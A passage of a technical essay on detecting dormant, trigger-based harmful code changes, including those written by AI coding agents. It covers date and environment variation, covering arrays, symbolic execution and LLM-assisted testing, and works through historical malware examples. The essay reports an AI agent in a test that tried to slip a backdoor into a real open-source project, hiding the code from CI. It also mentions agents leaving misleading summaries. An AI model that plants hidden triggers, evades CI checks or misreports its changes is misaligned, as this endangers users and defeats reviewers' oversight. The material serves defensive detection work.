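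## Running the changed code under other dates, accounts and environments

A tester can expose both versions of the billing change by altering the conditions that Testora would leave fixed. The tester changes the clock or removes the file on a copy of the system, then runs the code and checks what it did.

### Listing what the code reads

The procedure has four steps:

1. List everything the changed code reads from outside itself. This can include the clock, user accounts, the machine's name, environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts), files, feature flags and replies from the network.
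2. Take a snapshot of the system and its data, and restore it before every run.
3. Run the old and new versions under each chosen set of conditions.
4. Compare the files each version wrote, the database records it changed and the connections it opened.

A log of system calls isn't enough to make the list, because it shows only what the program read on the path it took, and some reads never appear in it. In *Temporal Search*, a study of worms that act on certain dates, Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues (2006) point out that Windows keeps the current time in memory that every program can see, so a program can check the date without making a system call. The tester therefore has to search the code as well, including code that the agent didn't touch but that uses the result, such as the nightly job.

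For the billing service, the conditions most worth varying are the date and whether the settings file exists. Four runs of the nightly job cover them:

| Conditions | Original code | Missing-file version | 2027 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, file present | Deletes invoices over seven years old | Same | Same |
| 2026, file missing | Deletes invoices over seven years old | Deletes every invoice | Stops with an error |
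| 2027, file present | Deletes invoices over seven years old | Same | Deletes every invoice |
| 2027, file missing | Deletes invoices over seven years old | Deletes every invoice | Deletes every invoice |

The old and new versions need to run under the same date in each comparison. Even the original job deletes some invoices in 2027 that it would have kept in 2026, so comparing the new code's runs under those two dates would show a difference even if the change had no effect. The copy also needs to be cut off from live systems, since a billing job may send real emails or charge real customers.

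### How Linux distributions vary the conditions

Some Linux distributions already run a similar procedure on thousands of packages to check that anyone who builds a package from its source code gets an identical file. A difference could mean that someone has tampered with the build. In 2024, according to Reproducible Builds' *Variations introduced when testing Debian packages*, Debian built each package twice and changed the machine's name, the user, the time zone, the language and the shell between the builds. On most types of machine, it also changed the date by 398 days. Debian's *reprotest* automates this kind of comparison and applies 14 kinds of variation by default, according to Arch Linux's manual page for it.

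These builds would not expose the billing change, because they compare the finished packages, not what the programs do when they run. A package containing the 2027 condition is the same file regardless of the build year. But tooling already exists for the hard part, running the same work automatically under different conditions.

Developers at openSUSE move the clock much further, usually by 16 years, because some software will probably stay in use for that long, as one of them explains in a bug report. In *Open-Source Community Tackling Y2K38 Epoch*, DeMaio (2026) reports that numerous packages failed to build or failed their tests when developers set the clock to 2038. On 19 January of that year, the number of seconds since 1970 becomes too large for a signed 32-bit integer, which some programs still use to store the time. DeMaio warns that any refactoring can bring the fault back if a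 developer picks the wrong number type. Such a change would be accidental and would stay dormant for more than a decade.

Many failures under a future date are harmless. Bernhard M. (2018) tested openSUSE packages under future dates and found that about 90% of the breakages affected only the packages' tests. A test may, for example, contain a date that its author assumed would always be in the future. Running the old version alongside the new one removes most of these false alarms, because a test with an outdated assumption fails in both. But the comparison can also hide a real difference if both runs stop before they reach the changed code.

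Secure connections cause the same trouble because they depend on certificates that expire. A machine whose clock is set several years ahead will reject those certificates. Bastian (2025), in *Building packages in the future*, advises Debian developers to change the clock in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards, and to set it back before the machine needs secure connections. If the code contacts other services while it runs, setting the clock back would mean it no longer ran under the chosen date. The tester would instead need to supply stand-in services with certificates valid on that date.

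### Packages with dates years ahead

How far a tester moves the clock matters. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages on NuGet, a public library of code for Microsoft's .NET platform. Somebody using the name shanhai666 published them in 2023 and 2024, and developers downloaded them 9,488 times. Nearly all of their code worked as advertised, but it included about 20 malicious lines among thousands of useful ones.

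Most of the packages help programs use a database. One has a trigger date of 8 August 2027, and others have 29 November 2028. After a package's trigger date, each database query has a 20% chance of shutting down the whole program. Debian's second build in May 2024 ran as if it were June 2025, which is more than two years before the first trigger date. Setting the clock 16 years ahead would have passed both dates.

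A tester who set the clock ahead would still have had to run enough queries to see the program fail. The program has an 80% chance of still running after one query but only about a 1% chance after 20, so a test that opened the database once and stopped would probably have found nothing.

The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, which controls industrial equipment, can shut down the program from the moment of installation, but only until 6 June 2028. A tester who ran the code only with the date set to 2040 would have missed this, so a sensible set of test dates includes today.

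Testers can find dates to try in the code. In one of the database packages, the year, month and day are ordinary numbers in the source, and in others the trigger date appears as a count of milliseconds since 1970. A tester can collect every number in a change that could be a date and run the code with the clock set shortly before and shortly after each date, which takes two runs for the 2027 billing change.

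Sharp7Extend has a second fault, which begins 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts. From then on, 80% of the program's commands to the equipment fail while appearing to succeed. A ten-minute test would miss this fault whatever the starting date. Moving the clock two hours ahead while the program is running would expose it, because the package uses the calendar time at the start to calculate when the failures begin.

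### The Kama Sutra worm

Crandall and colleagues describe the Kama Sutra worm, which deleted files on the third day of every month. It checked the day only once, 30 minutes after it infected the computer or the computer restarted.

Suppose an analyst infects a test machine with the worm on 1 January and speeds up its clock so that a year passes in an hour. The worm checks the date thirty simulated minutes later, when it is still 1 January and not the third of the month, and never checks again. The machine then runs through the third of every month that year without losing a file.

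To catch Kama Sutra, the analyst has to boot the machine on the third of the month and run it for more than half an hour. Testing every day of a month this way, for 40 minutes each, would take about 21 hours on one machine, or 40 minutes on 31 copies. That is practical, but an analyst who didn't know about the delay might have stopped each run after ten minutes.

Crandall and colleagues therefore tried to find the time conditions in the running code, so that nobody has to guess them. Their method has three stages:

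1. **Find the clocks.** They ran the infected system in a virtual machine at four slightly different speeds, for about eight seconds each, and counted how often the system updated each location in memory. A location that holds a clock changes faster when simulated time runs faster. They kept the 100 locations that matched best and checked which of them counted in equal steps.
2. **Follow the time.** They labelled each value that a program read from a clock and tracked it through every calculation until the program compared it with something, such as the number 13.
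3. **Work back to a date.** From the comparison and the calculations before it, they determined when the condition would hold. By reversing the outcome of a comparison, an analyst can also see what the program would do next without waiting for the date.

Changing the speed was essential. When the machine was busy running Kama Sutra at normal speed, 202 other memory locations tracked real time more closely than the group containing the two clocks that mattered. Changing the speed moved that group to the top of the list.

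They tried the tracking stage on six real worms:

| Worm | When it acted | What the software found |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | Spread until the 20th of the month, then attacked the White House's internet address until the 28th | Both days |
| Blaster.E | Attacked a website from the 16th of each month, and throughout September to December | The day but not the months |
| Klez.A | Emptied files on the 13th of every other month | The day but not the months |
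| MyParty.A | Spread from 25 to 29 January 2002 | The days but not the month |
| Kama Sutra | Deleted files on the 3rd, after its delay | Nothing useful |
| Sober.X | Acted a set number of days after 29 October 2005 | Nothing useful |

The software missed the months because a computer calculates them in a loop, subtracting each month's length in turn from a total number of days. It could track direct arithmetic but not a result that depends on how many times a loop runs. Kama Sutra and Sober.X were written in Visual Basic, which stores dates as text, and the software couldn't handle the text conversion either.

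The researchers also did much of the work by hand. The search for clocks was automatic, except for clocks that depend on other clocks. But they manually separated the worms' comparisons from those of Windows, with the help of a simple filter on memory addresses, and then worked out the dates themselves. After analysing the worms manually, they concluded that better tracking would find all the conditions. This was a promising prototype for 2006, but nobody could have run it on every code change.

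Sober.X got the time from a list of 40 internet time servers instead of the computer's own clock, so changing the local clock would have made no difference. Crandall and colleagues redirected those requests to a machine they controlled. An agent's change could likewise depend on a date in a reply from another service, so network replies belong on the list of things to vary.

### Several conditions at once

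So far, each test has varied one or two conditions. Eight conditions that either hold or don't give 2^8 = 256 combinations, and every further condition doubles the number. At two minutes a run, 256 runs take about eight and a half hours. Twenty conditions give more than a million combinations, which would take about four years.

A tester can avoid most of this work by covering only the four combinations for each pair of conditions: both hold, neither holds, only the first holds, and only the second holds. For eight conditions, six runs are enough. None of the conditions holds in the first run. Each condition holds in three of the other five runs, and no two conditions hold in the same three.

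| Condition | Runs in which it holds |
|---|---|
| The year is 2027 | 2, 3, 4 |
| The settings file is missing | 2, 3, 5 |
| The account of the change's owner is disabled | 2, 3, 6 |
| The machine has a production name | 2, 4, 5 |
| Nothing marks the run as CI | 2, 4, 6 |
| The new feature flag is on | 2, 5, 6 |
| The payment service doesn't answer | 3, 4, 5 |
| The machine has been running for over an hour | 3, 4, 6 |

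Each condition holds in three of five runs, so any two conditions hold together at least once. No two conditions hold in the same three runs, so each also holds at least once without the other. Neither condition holds in the first run.

These six runs would expose the two billing changes and a check like Davis Lu's, which depended on one account. Having each condition hold in three runs also helps because one condition can hide a fault that another triggers. If the payment service doesn't answer, the nightly job may stop before it deletes anything, so runs 3, 4 and 5 could miss a fault that run 2 reveals.

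The six runs can still miss a trigger that needs three conditions. Suppose the payload runs only if the settings file is missing, nothing marks the run as CI and the machine has been running for over an hour. The first two conditions hold together only in run 2, but the machine has just started in that run, so the payload doesn't run. Of the 56 possible sets of three conditions, 13 don't hold together in any of the six runs.

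Covering every combination of three conditions takes more runs, but not many more. Colbourn gives a plan, called a covering array, that covers every three-way combination of ten two-valued conditions in 13 runs. The number of runs grows slowly as conditions are added. According to NIST's *Semiconductor Design Verification Technical Plan*, 71 tests cover all of the more than 1.3 billion three-way combinations of 1,000 such conditions. Finding the smallest possible covering array is usually an unsolved problem, as NIST's introduction to covering arrays explains, but a tester can use one that is slightly longer than necessary.

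The same idea works on deliberately hidden triggers. Kampel, Kitsos and Simos (2022), in *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits*, tested an encryption circuit with a 128-bit key for malicious additions. They could locate any addition triggered by a pattern of up to eight bits, and their method compared well with random testing. According to the abstract published by SBA Research (2022), the guarantee depends on specific assumptions and applies to "combinational" Trojans. These have no memory, so the guarantee does not cover Trojans that count events or wait before acting.

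For software, the weak point is usually the list of conditions. A covering array combines the listed conditions thoroughly, but it leaves out any condition that nobody listed. It also reduces the date to two values, such as 2027 or any other year. Testing with the year set to 2027 is useful only because the number 2027 appears in the code, and it would not have helped find the Kama Sutra worm's trigger, which was the third of the month.

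### Code that behaves differently in tests

In July 2026, an AI agent submitted a real pull request containing code of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing agents' hacking abilities with open internet access and some safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the pull request combined a working bug fix with hidden code that the agent had set not to run in continuous integration (CI).

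SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the project's maintainer that the pull request contained malware. He began to doubt himself when other accounts disagreed, so he ran the code in his own isolated environment and used Claude to help evaluate it. This confirmed his conclusion, and the maintainer closed the request. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

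A passing CI run would have correctly shown that the bug fix worked, but nothing about the rest. Demir's run was more informative because it took place outside CI.

Code can also act sooner in CI than on a developer's computer. In February 2026, researchers found a worm in at least 19 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It stole some credentials immediately and waited before doing anything else. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) puts the delay at 48 hours, plus up to 48 more depending on the machine, but CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* reports that the worm skipped the delay in CI. A one-hour test in CI could therefore have shown later behavior that the same test on a developer's computer would have missed.

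Running the change both in CI and outside it is better than choosing one, and a difference between the two runs is a reason to investigate. Ordinary programs sometimes behave differently in CI, for example by turning off coloured output, so rejecting every difference would be too strict. A difference in which files the code reads or which servers it contacts is much harder to justify.

Some conditions are too specific to find by trying different environments. In *Active Supply Chain Attack*, Likhith (2026) analysed three malicious versions of node-ipc, an npm package with over 10 million weekly downloads. The analysis reports that one version does nothing unless a hash of its own file's path matches a stored value. A hash is a number that is easy to calculate from the path but practically impossible to turn back into it, so a tester would have to guess the attacker's intended target.

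The security company Socket reads the same lines differently. It says that the comparison uses only the file's name and that the package can steal credentials whether or not the name matches. Socket's reading seems more likely, because Likhith also says that the malicious file is identical in all three versions, and he agrees that two of them steal credentials everywhere. Neither Socket nor Likhith identified the intended target.

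Reading the change would have been more useful here than running it in more environments. The attacker added about 80,000 characters of scrambled code on a single line, more than tripling the file's size. A reviewer of a refactoring can reject such a line without knowing what it does.

### Making tests resemble production

A test environment usually has a different name, different accounts and less data than the live system, and it often has a variable that marks it as a test. Removing these differences makes it harder for code to behave well only in tests. It also exposes honest mistakes that depend on the size of the data or on an account that exists only in the live system.

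An exact copy is risky because it contains customers' data and working passwords. The node-ipc payload, which searched for more than 90 kinds of credentials and settings, would have found real ones in such a copy. The tester can keep the copy realistic by putting fake credentials in the usual places, then check whether any program reads them or sends them out.

The imitation also has to be realistic enough for the code to behave normally. When Crandall and colleagues first ran Code Red, their simulated network left its connection attempts unanswered, and the worm appeared to check the date only once. After they made the network refuse the connections, as real machines often do, the worm checked the date after every attempt. They also warn that malicious code can look for signs of a virtual machine, such as unusual speed, or test whether it has a real internet connection. A team can reduce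 this risk by testing on the same kind of cloud machine it uses in production, where a virtual machine is normal.

Both versions of the billing change would work correctly even on a perfect copy of today's system, so the tester has to make the copy resemble production as it will be later.

The company knows some of these conditions in advance. It has a schedule for migrations, expiring certificates and staff departures, and its engineers know which flags they intend to turn on. If they plan to move the settings in the spring, they can remove the old file from a copy of the environment now and run the nightly job there. The agent writing the change usually can't see those plans, so someone who can should choose which conditions to test.

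## Finding triggers by exploring branches the tests never took

Choosing the conditions in advance works only if somebody thinks of the right one, such as the removal of the settings file. A second family of dynamic checks starts from the code instead. A branch is a point where a program can go one of two ways, as in "if the settings file exists", and the program takes only one side each time it reaches the branch. These tools look for a side that no run has taken, then work out what date, files or network replies would make the program take it.

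### Label, snapshot, solve and rerun

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis*, describe an early tool of this kind, which they built for Windows malware whose source code they did not have. It works in four steps:

1. Label every value the program gets from outside, such as the current time, the contents of a file or the answer to whether a file exists. If the program copies a labelled value or calculates with it, label the result too and record how the two are related.
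2. At each branch that depends on a labelled value, save a snapshot of the program's memory. Then let the program continue.
3. When the program is about to exit, or after 20 seconds, return to the latest snapshot and solve for a value that would have sent the program down the other side.
4. Write that value into memory and run the program from there. Repeat until no snapshots are left.

The new value must also pass the checks that the program passed earlier. In one of their examples, a program reads a whole number x and prints "ok" only if x is above 0 and below 2. If x is 2, the program passes the check against 0, fails the check against 2 and exits. The tool returns to the failed check and looks for an x that is below 2 but still above 0. It picks 1, and the program prints "ok". The tool then returns to the check against 0 and picks a number that fails it, and the program exits. After these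 three runs, the tool can report that the program prints "ok" only when x is 1.

The tool must also change every copy of the value. If it changed only the copy that the branch checks, the program would continue with two different values for the same input, which could never happen in a real run. The tool updates the copies using the relationships it recorded, but it can record only addition, subtraction and multiplication by fixed numbers. If the program has used the value in another way, for example to look something up in a table, the tool leaves the other side of the branch unexplored.

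### The Blaster worm's date check

Blaster was a worm that attacked a website on certain dates. In simplified form, its check was:

```
if number(day) > 15 and number(month) >= 8:
    attack()
```

Suppose an analyst runs Blaster on 1 January. The day is 1, so the condition fails and an ordinary run shows no attack. But the tool saved a snapshot when the worm compared the day with 15, so it returns there and changes the day to, say, 16. The worm then compares the month with 8. The month is still 1, so this check fails too. The tool returns to a snapshot it saved at this second comparison and changes the month to 8, and the attack begins without anyone changing the clock. From the two comparisons, the analyst can tell when the attack would happen on a real computer.

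The Blaster worm gets the day and month from Windows as text and converts them into numbers. Text conversion had prevented Crandall and colleagues' tracking from working on the Kama Sutra worm. Moser and colleagues' tool can follow Blaster's conversion, which uses only subtraction, addition and multiplication by ten.

The recorded condition is also more exact than a description of it. Moser and colleagues say that Blaster attacks after 15 August, but the code they print attacks only when the day of the month is above 15. A tester who relied on the description and set the clock to 1 September would not have seen the attack.

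### Results on 308 malware samples

Moser and colleagues ran the tool on 308 samples that an anti-virus company had collected. Of these, 229 read at least one of the inputs the tool monitored, and 172 used such an input to decide which branch to take. Exploring the branches not taken revealed over 10% more code in 151 samples, almost half of the set, and more than tripled the code found in 43.

The largest increase was for the Plexus.B worm, where the tool reached about 35 times as much code as an ordinary run. The worm ran its payload only if its own file name contained "upu.exe", and the analysed copy had a different name.

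The extra code found by exploring an untaken branch is not always harmful. Many samples check whether another copy of themselves is already running, and the unexplored branch just exits. But the Kriz virus does damage only if a certain file is already present. If the file is absent, Kriz copies itself into a system folder and stops. This resembles the billing change, except that the billing change depends on a file being missing.

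For 42% of the samples, the tool reached its limit of 100 seconds per sample with paths left to explore. Moser and colleagues chose a short limit to process many samples, but a company checking a single change could allow hours. Even when the tool finished within the limit, its search could still be incomplete because it skipped any branch it could not solve.

A snapshot of the program's memory does not include anything outside the program, so the tool blocked network connections, told the malware that its messages had been sent, and answered its requests with random characters. A checker for the billing service would also have to save and restore the database, because invoices deleted in one run of the nightly job would still be missing after the checker returned to its snapshot.

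### Running a program on unknown values

*Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2008) uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknown values instead of real ones. Each branch adds a condition on the unknowns. A program called a solver then looks for values that satisfy the conditions, to determine which sides of the branch the program could take.

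The main example is a worm that attacks only at 10:06 on 9 November. A tester who picked a random minute of the year would have a 1 in 525,600 chance of triggering it. But the code makes only four comparisons, for the day, hour, month and minute, so it has five paths, one for failing each comparison and one for passing them all. For the path that passes them all, the solver returns the exact time.

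Their tool, MineSweeper, treats only the chosen inputs as unknown and runs everything else normally. In the experiments, fewer than 1 in 10,000 instructions involved an unknown value. Its solver can also handle calculations that Moser and colleagues' tool had to skip, such as operations on individual bits.

MineSweeper took between 2 and 28 minutes to analyse each of four real programs. In the NetSky worm, it found an attack set for 26 February 2004 between 6 and 9 a.m. It also found all the known triggers in the MyDoom worm and a commercial keylogger. The researchers chose programs they knew had triggers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the tool would find one in an unfamiliar program.

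The keylogger recorded keystrokes only in windows whose titles contained certain text. It compared the text one character at a time, which created a new branch at every character and made MineSweeper's analysis very slow. After the researchers gave MineSweeper a short summary of what the text-search function does, the analysis took two minutes. Such a summary has to be written only once for each library function.

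### Forcing a branch open

When the solver cannot find an answer in a reasonable time, a tool can use forced execution, which takes the other side of a branch without satisfying its condition. This shows what the code on that side does, but the program may reach a state that could never occur in a real run. Samhi and Bartel (2021) make this criticism of X-Force, a forced-execution tool, in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*.

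Moser and colleagues ran into a milder form of the problem. Programs often check that a stored memory address is not empty before they use it. To explore the other branch of that check, their tool filled in an arbitrary address, and the program was very likely to crash when it used that address.

In the billing service, forced execution would give a misleading result. The nightly job deletes an invoice if it is old enough, so a tool that forced the deletion branch would delete even an invoice issued yesterday, in both the original code and the changed code. The test would therefore show only that the job can delete invoices.

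Forced execution is more useful when the hidden code does something the program has no legitimate reason to do. If forcing a branch made the billing service send out passwords, a reviewer could reject the change without knowing what would trigger that branch.

### Searching for triggers without running the code

Static checks can also look for triggers. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) builds on the observation that a logic bomb's payload may look normal while its condition is unusually narrow. One example is a hypothetical navigation app for soldiers that requests the shortest route until a certain date and a long one afterwards. Requesting routes is the app's job, so a search for harmful actions would find nothing wrong.

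TriggerScope searches Android apps for conditions that compare the time, the phone's location or a text message with specific values. It then checks whether each condition controls an operation on a list of sensitive ones. In a test on 14 malicious apps and 9,313 presumed harmless, it flagged all 14 malicious apps and 35 of the others (0.38%). Two of those 35 contained backdoors, one of which would unlock a phone for anyone who texted it a particular long string.

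Flagging every app with a check on these inputs would have raised 1,386 false alarms. Counting only suspiciously narrow checks cut this by two-thirds, to 462. Also requiring a sensitive operation cut it to 117, and the full analysis cut it to 35. However, 14 malicious apps is a small sample, and a team working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, had written 11 of them to imitate state-sponsored malware.

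Samhi and Bartel tried to reproduce these results. TriggerScope was not publicly available, so they built their own version from the published description and ran it on 508,122 apps. It finished analyzing about 80% of them and flagged 99,651. The researchers put the false-positive rate at 17% or more. Nearly all the conditions it found involved time. Ordinary apps often compare times, for example to end a free trial or stop trying to open the camera after a few seconds.

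On a separate set of 11,338 harmless apps, Samhi and Bartel could lower the false-positive rate to about 0.3% by removing over 90% of the operations from the sensitive list, but the tool then missed 70% to 95% of the apps in a malicious set. They could also restrict the search to code in the app's own package, but in some apps this meant ignoring more than 93% of the code.

This does not prove the original result was wrong. The list of harmless apps from the 2016 study had been lost, and its researchers could not run their tool on the new set. The miss rates may also be too high, because some of the malicious apps may not have contained a logic bomb. But the replication shows that a low false-positive rate can depend on details that a paper doesn't report.

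The tool seems more useful as a guide for a human analyst. When Samhi and Bartel inspected 200 apps by hand, its output let them locate the malicious code in less than two minutes on average.

Samhi, Li and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the false alarms with *Difuzer*, a tool that trains on apps presumed harmless and then reports conditions that differ from the usual ones. The researchers judged 99.02% of the reported operations suspicious for the app in question, such as a calculator reading the phone's location. Only 29.7% were logic bombs, so a person would still have to pick those out. The tool took less than 35 seconds per app on average.

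It found, for example, an app that stopped if the phone's model name contained "Emulator", which indicates a simulated phone of the kind testers use. TriggerScope would have missed this because it doesn't check the model name.

For the same reason, TriggerScope's method would miss the version of the billing change that returns 0 when the settings file is missing. A similar tool for server software could flag the 2027 version because it compares the current year with a fixed number. Returning 0 is not a sensitive operation, but TriggerScope also looks for conditions that change a value used by a later condition, and the nightly job compares an invoice's age with the zero. Extending the tool to cover files would be easy, but it would then probably flag many harmless fallback values.

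### Too many paths, one-way functions and missing code

The number of paths through a program grows as fast as the number of combinations of test conditions. The University of Maryland's *Concolic Execution* (2026), a set of course slides, shows a function with three independent conditions and lists its eight possible paths.

Loops add to the paths that symbolic execution has to explore. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that opens image files, each of which states how many entries its directory contains, up to 65,535. Symbolic execution may split at each pass through the loop over these entries, into one path that stops and one that continues, and run out of time before it reaches the code after the loop.

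Taking each side of every branch requires far fewer runs than following every path. In the Maryland example, two runs are enough, one in which all three conditions hold and one in which none does. These two runs would usually expose a payload that depends on one condition, but not a payload that needs a particular mix of true and false conditions.

Some conditions are too hard for the solver. Brumley and colleagues give the example of an attack that runs only if the hash of an input equals a stored number. The solver has no practical way to work back from the hash to the input. Forced execution could still show what the attack does, but not what input triggers it. If the attack's code is also encrypted and only the right input can decrypt it, forced execution would not show what the attack does either.

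Moser and colleagues suggest that frequent unsolvable branches could be a warning sign, and that an analyst should then look more closely. This makes sense for an agent's refactoring, because an agent asked to tidy a billing service has little reason to add a branch that depends on a hash. Ordinary programs do use hashes, though, for example to check passwords.

A tool also cannot explore code that does not exist yet. Fratantonio and colleagues acknowledge that TriggerScope cannot examine instructions that an app downloads later, or a decision made on a remote server. But it can detect that the app loads code this way, which may be enough reason to reject a change. In the ticket series that Steinberg and Gal gave to coding agents, the code for the third ticket did not exist when the agent finished the first, so exploring the first change could not have reached it. A company would therefore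 need to repeat the check whenever somebody changes the code involved.

Data that arrives later is a smaller problem than code that arrives later, because a tool can treat the data as unknown. The quota checks Google added in May 2025 already contained the faulty code, and only the policy with blank fields was missing. A tool that let any field be blank would probably have found the crash before that policy arrived. Similarly, a tool that treated the flag on each order as unknown could have activated the unused Power Peg function in Knight Capital's 2005 order software and found that the function no longer stopped.

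### Letting language models choose and solve branches

Several recent tools give parts of this work to language models. *Agentic Concolic Execution* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses two AI agents. One reads a record of an ordinary run, picks a branch that no run has taken and states the condition for reaching it. The other looks for an input that meets the condition, and may call a solver or write a short program to help. The tool then runs the original program on that input and checks whether the run reached the intended lines.

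The agents can state a condition in plain words, which is sometimes far shorter than a formula. One test program counts the numbers a computer can represent between its two inputs and fails if there are 20 or fewer. A traditional tool adds conditions at every pass through the counting loop and soon has hundreds. The agent stated the requirement in a few lines, and its partner wrote code to calculate inputs that met it.

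On eight C and C++ programs, the agents reached on average 115% to 233% more branches than four established symbolic tools, which ran for 48 hours each. They also found 11 previously unknown bugs in the wider set of programs tested. Each input took 69 seconds to generate and cost $0.21. One of the symbolic tools produced inputs about 800 times faster, but the agents needed an average of 31 inputs to match the best result from those tools. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

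The agents could also change the environment a program runs in. In the calculator program bc, one branch runs only if a request for memory fails, which rarely happens in tests. The agents replaced the function that allocates memory with one that starts failing after about 30 requests, and ran bc with it. Triggering the billing change also requires changing the program's environment, but removing a settings file is much simpler than replacing a memory function.

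Luo and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts on one program. In 36% of them, no input could have reached the chosen branch, and in 30% the program hit a bug on the way there. In 24%, the agent had stated the condition incorrectly. A wrong condition usually only wastes a run, since the tool checks where the program went. But according to a standard measuring tool, only 84% of the runs it reported as successful had reached their target. The agents can also overlook a trigger, and Luo and colleagues say that their method cannot verify a program.

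Other researchers keep the traditional solver and use a language model to help it with code it can't handle. *ATLANTIS* (2025) has a model write stand-ins for outside functions that the solver can't analyse, such as those that receive network data. Zhu and colleagues have an agent rewrite the program itself so that symbolic execution gets further. For the image program, the agent replaced the unknown number of directory entries with 23, the most that could fit in the 300-byte test file. Across 32 programs, the rewriting let symbolic execution reach 3.69 times as many lines on average.

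These rewrites can change what a program does, so Zhu and colleagues rerun every resulting test on the original program. This step is essential for finding triggers. If the agent removed a hash check, for example, symbolic execution could explore the code behind it, but the resulting test would probably fail the check in the original.

Language models can also guide fuzzers. In *Locus* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes intermediate conditions that show whether a fuzzer is getting closer to a chosen place in the code. This made eight fuzzers 41.6 times faster on average at finding real vulnerabilities. The results for these tools show how well they reach unfamiliar code, but none was tested on changes that stay dormant until a later date or setting, so we don't know how many of those they would find.

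### Exploring only what the agent changed

Malware analysts usually have no source code, no earlier version and no reliable description of what the program should do. A company reviewing an agent's change normally has the source code, the earlier version and a request that says what the agent was supposed to do. The diff may also contain only one or two new branches, which makes the number of paths far more manageable.

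For the billing service, the checker can treat the settings file's presence, the limit in it and an invoice's age as unknown. It can then search for an invoice that the new code deletes but the intended version would keep:

```
intended code deletes if:
    file exists  and age >= limit
    file missing and age >= 2555

new code deletes if:
    file exists  and age >= limit
    file missing and age >= 0

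find a case where only the new code deletes:
    file missing, age 0
```

The checker can now remove the file from a copy of the system and run the nightly job on an invoice issued that day. If the invoice disappears, the reviewer has the trigger and a demonstration of the harm.

Fratantonio and colleagues point out that path exploration may reach hidden code without showing whether its behaviour is malicious. For a refactoring, comparing the new version with the old one also solves this problem, because an unexplained difference is enough reason to flag the change.

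Exploring a small change should also be cheap and quick. At Luo and colleagues' average of $0.21 and 69 seconds per input, reaching ten untested branches would cost about $2 and take less than 12 minutes if each needed only one attempt. Their tool also has to insert tracking statements into the source code, but after a later change it only has to redo this for the functions that changed.

Several new tools generate tests for a particular change. *DiffTestGen* (2026) gives a language model a pull request and its surrounding code, runs the tests the model writes, and reports back which lines they reached. It repeats this until the tests cover everything or stop making progress. In the missing-file version of the billing change, this feedback would show that no test had reached "return 0", and the model could then write a test without the file. The feedback would help less if a test reached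 that line but didn't go on to run the nightly job.

*ADAPT* (2026) looks for tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one, which shows that they exercise the new behaviour. Developers often don't write such tests. *ADAPT* cites a study of 160 popular GitHub projects in which, on average, 63% of merged pull requests that changed production code changed no test files.

Looking only at branches in the added lines would still miss some dormant changes. The IT manager who committed fraud at a state agency had disabled a line that notified the security office, so his change added no branch. To find a missing safeguard, the checker has to explore the old version too and run the same inputs on both. The comparison would show that the old code sends a notification and the new code doesn't.

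A branch can also be hidden inside a library function. An agent could replace the five-line billing function with a single call that returns the limit, or 0 if it can't find one. The diff would no longer contain the word "if", but the program would still behave differently without the file. The checker therefore needs to trace every changed value through the functions that produce it and the code that uses it, including the nightly job.

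Another approach is to state rules the code must never break and have a tool search for violations. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, in which a language model proposes rules that the code should always obey and a fuzzer tries to break them. For the billing service, the company could supply its own rule that the nightly job never deletes an invoice less than seven years old. Testing this rule would catch the zero however the agent wrote it, as long as the fuzzer also varied the settings file and the date.

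## Recording conditional effects and watching after the task ends

A fuzzer can test the rule about seven-year-old invoices only under the conditions someone lets it vary. If the after-task summary listed the other conditions, a reader could judge them.

### What the summary should list

Five entries would make most dormant changes visible:

- each new or altered condition, and what it reads, such as the clock, a file or an account
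- changed lines that no test ran
- the value the code now uses when something is missing
- scheduled jobs and other work set to run later
- the conditions under which somebody ran the code, and relevant ones that nobody tried

For the version of the billing change that returns 0 when the settings file is missing, the summary might then read:

> I moved the seven-year invoice retention period from a constant in the code to the settings file. The limit now depends on whether that file exists. Without it, the limit is 0 days, and the existing nightly job would delete every invoice. All 212 tests pass, but none of them ran the changed line "return 0". I tried the change for 2026 with the file present, but not for later years or with the file missing. I scheduled no new work to run later.

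The 2027 version would have different entries, and one of them would be no help.

| Entry | Missing-file version | 2027 version |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions | Whether the file exists | Whether the year is 2027 or later |
| Lines that no test ran | "return 0" | "return 0" |
| Missing values | 0 days without the file | No new value; the job stops with an error |
| Work set to run later | Nothing new | Nothing new |
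| Not tried | File missing | Any date after 2026 |

The most useful words in the new summary, "would delete every invoice", are also the hardest to produce, because they depend on the nightly job. A program can fill in most of the rest by comparing the conditions in the old and new code and reading the test tool's output. It should do so where possible, because a dishonest agent could leave an entry out. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a similar design that attaches a file path, line number or measurement to every claim in a summary and shows reviewers which findings are uncertain.

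An accident at Google shows why blank fields need their own entry. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), staff left one field blank when they set up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian customer, in early 2023. The system defaulted to a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. The customer and Google needed several days to restore it. A true summary in 2023 could have been "Set up the private cloud with the requested capacity." The staff did not know about the default, so only a tool that looked up what a blank field does could have recorded it.

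The entry should also name the code that uses the default. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect there and would apply only if other code omitted the limit.

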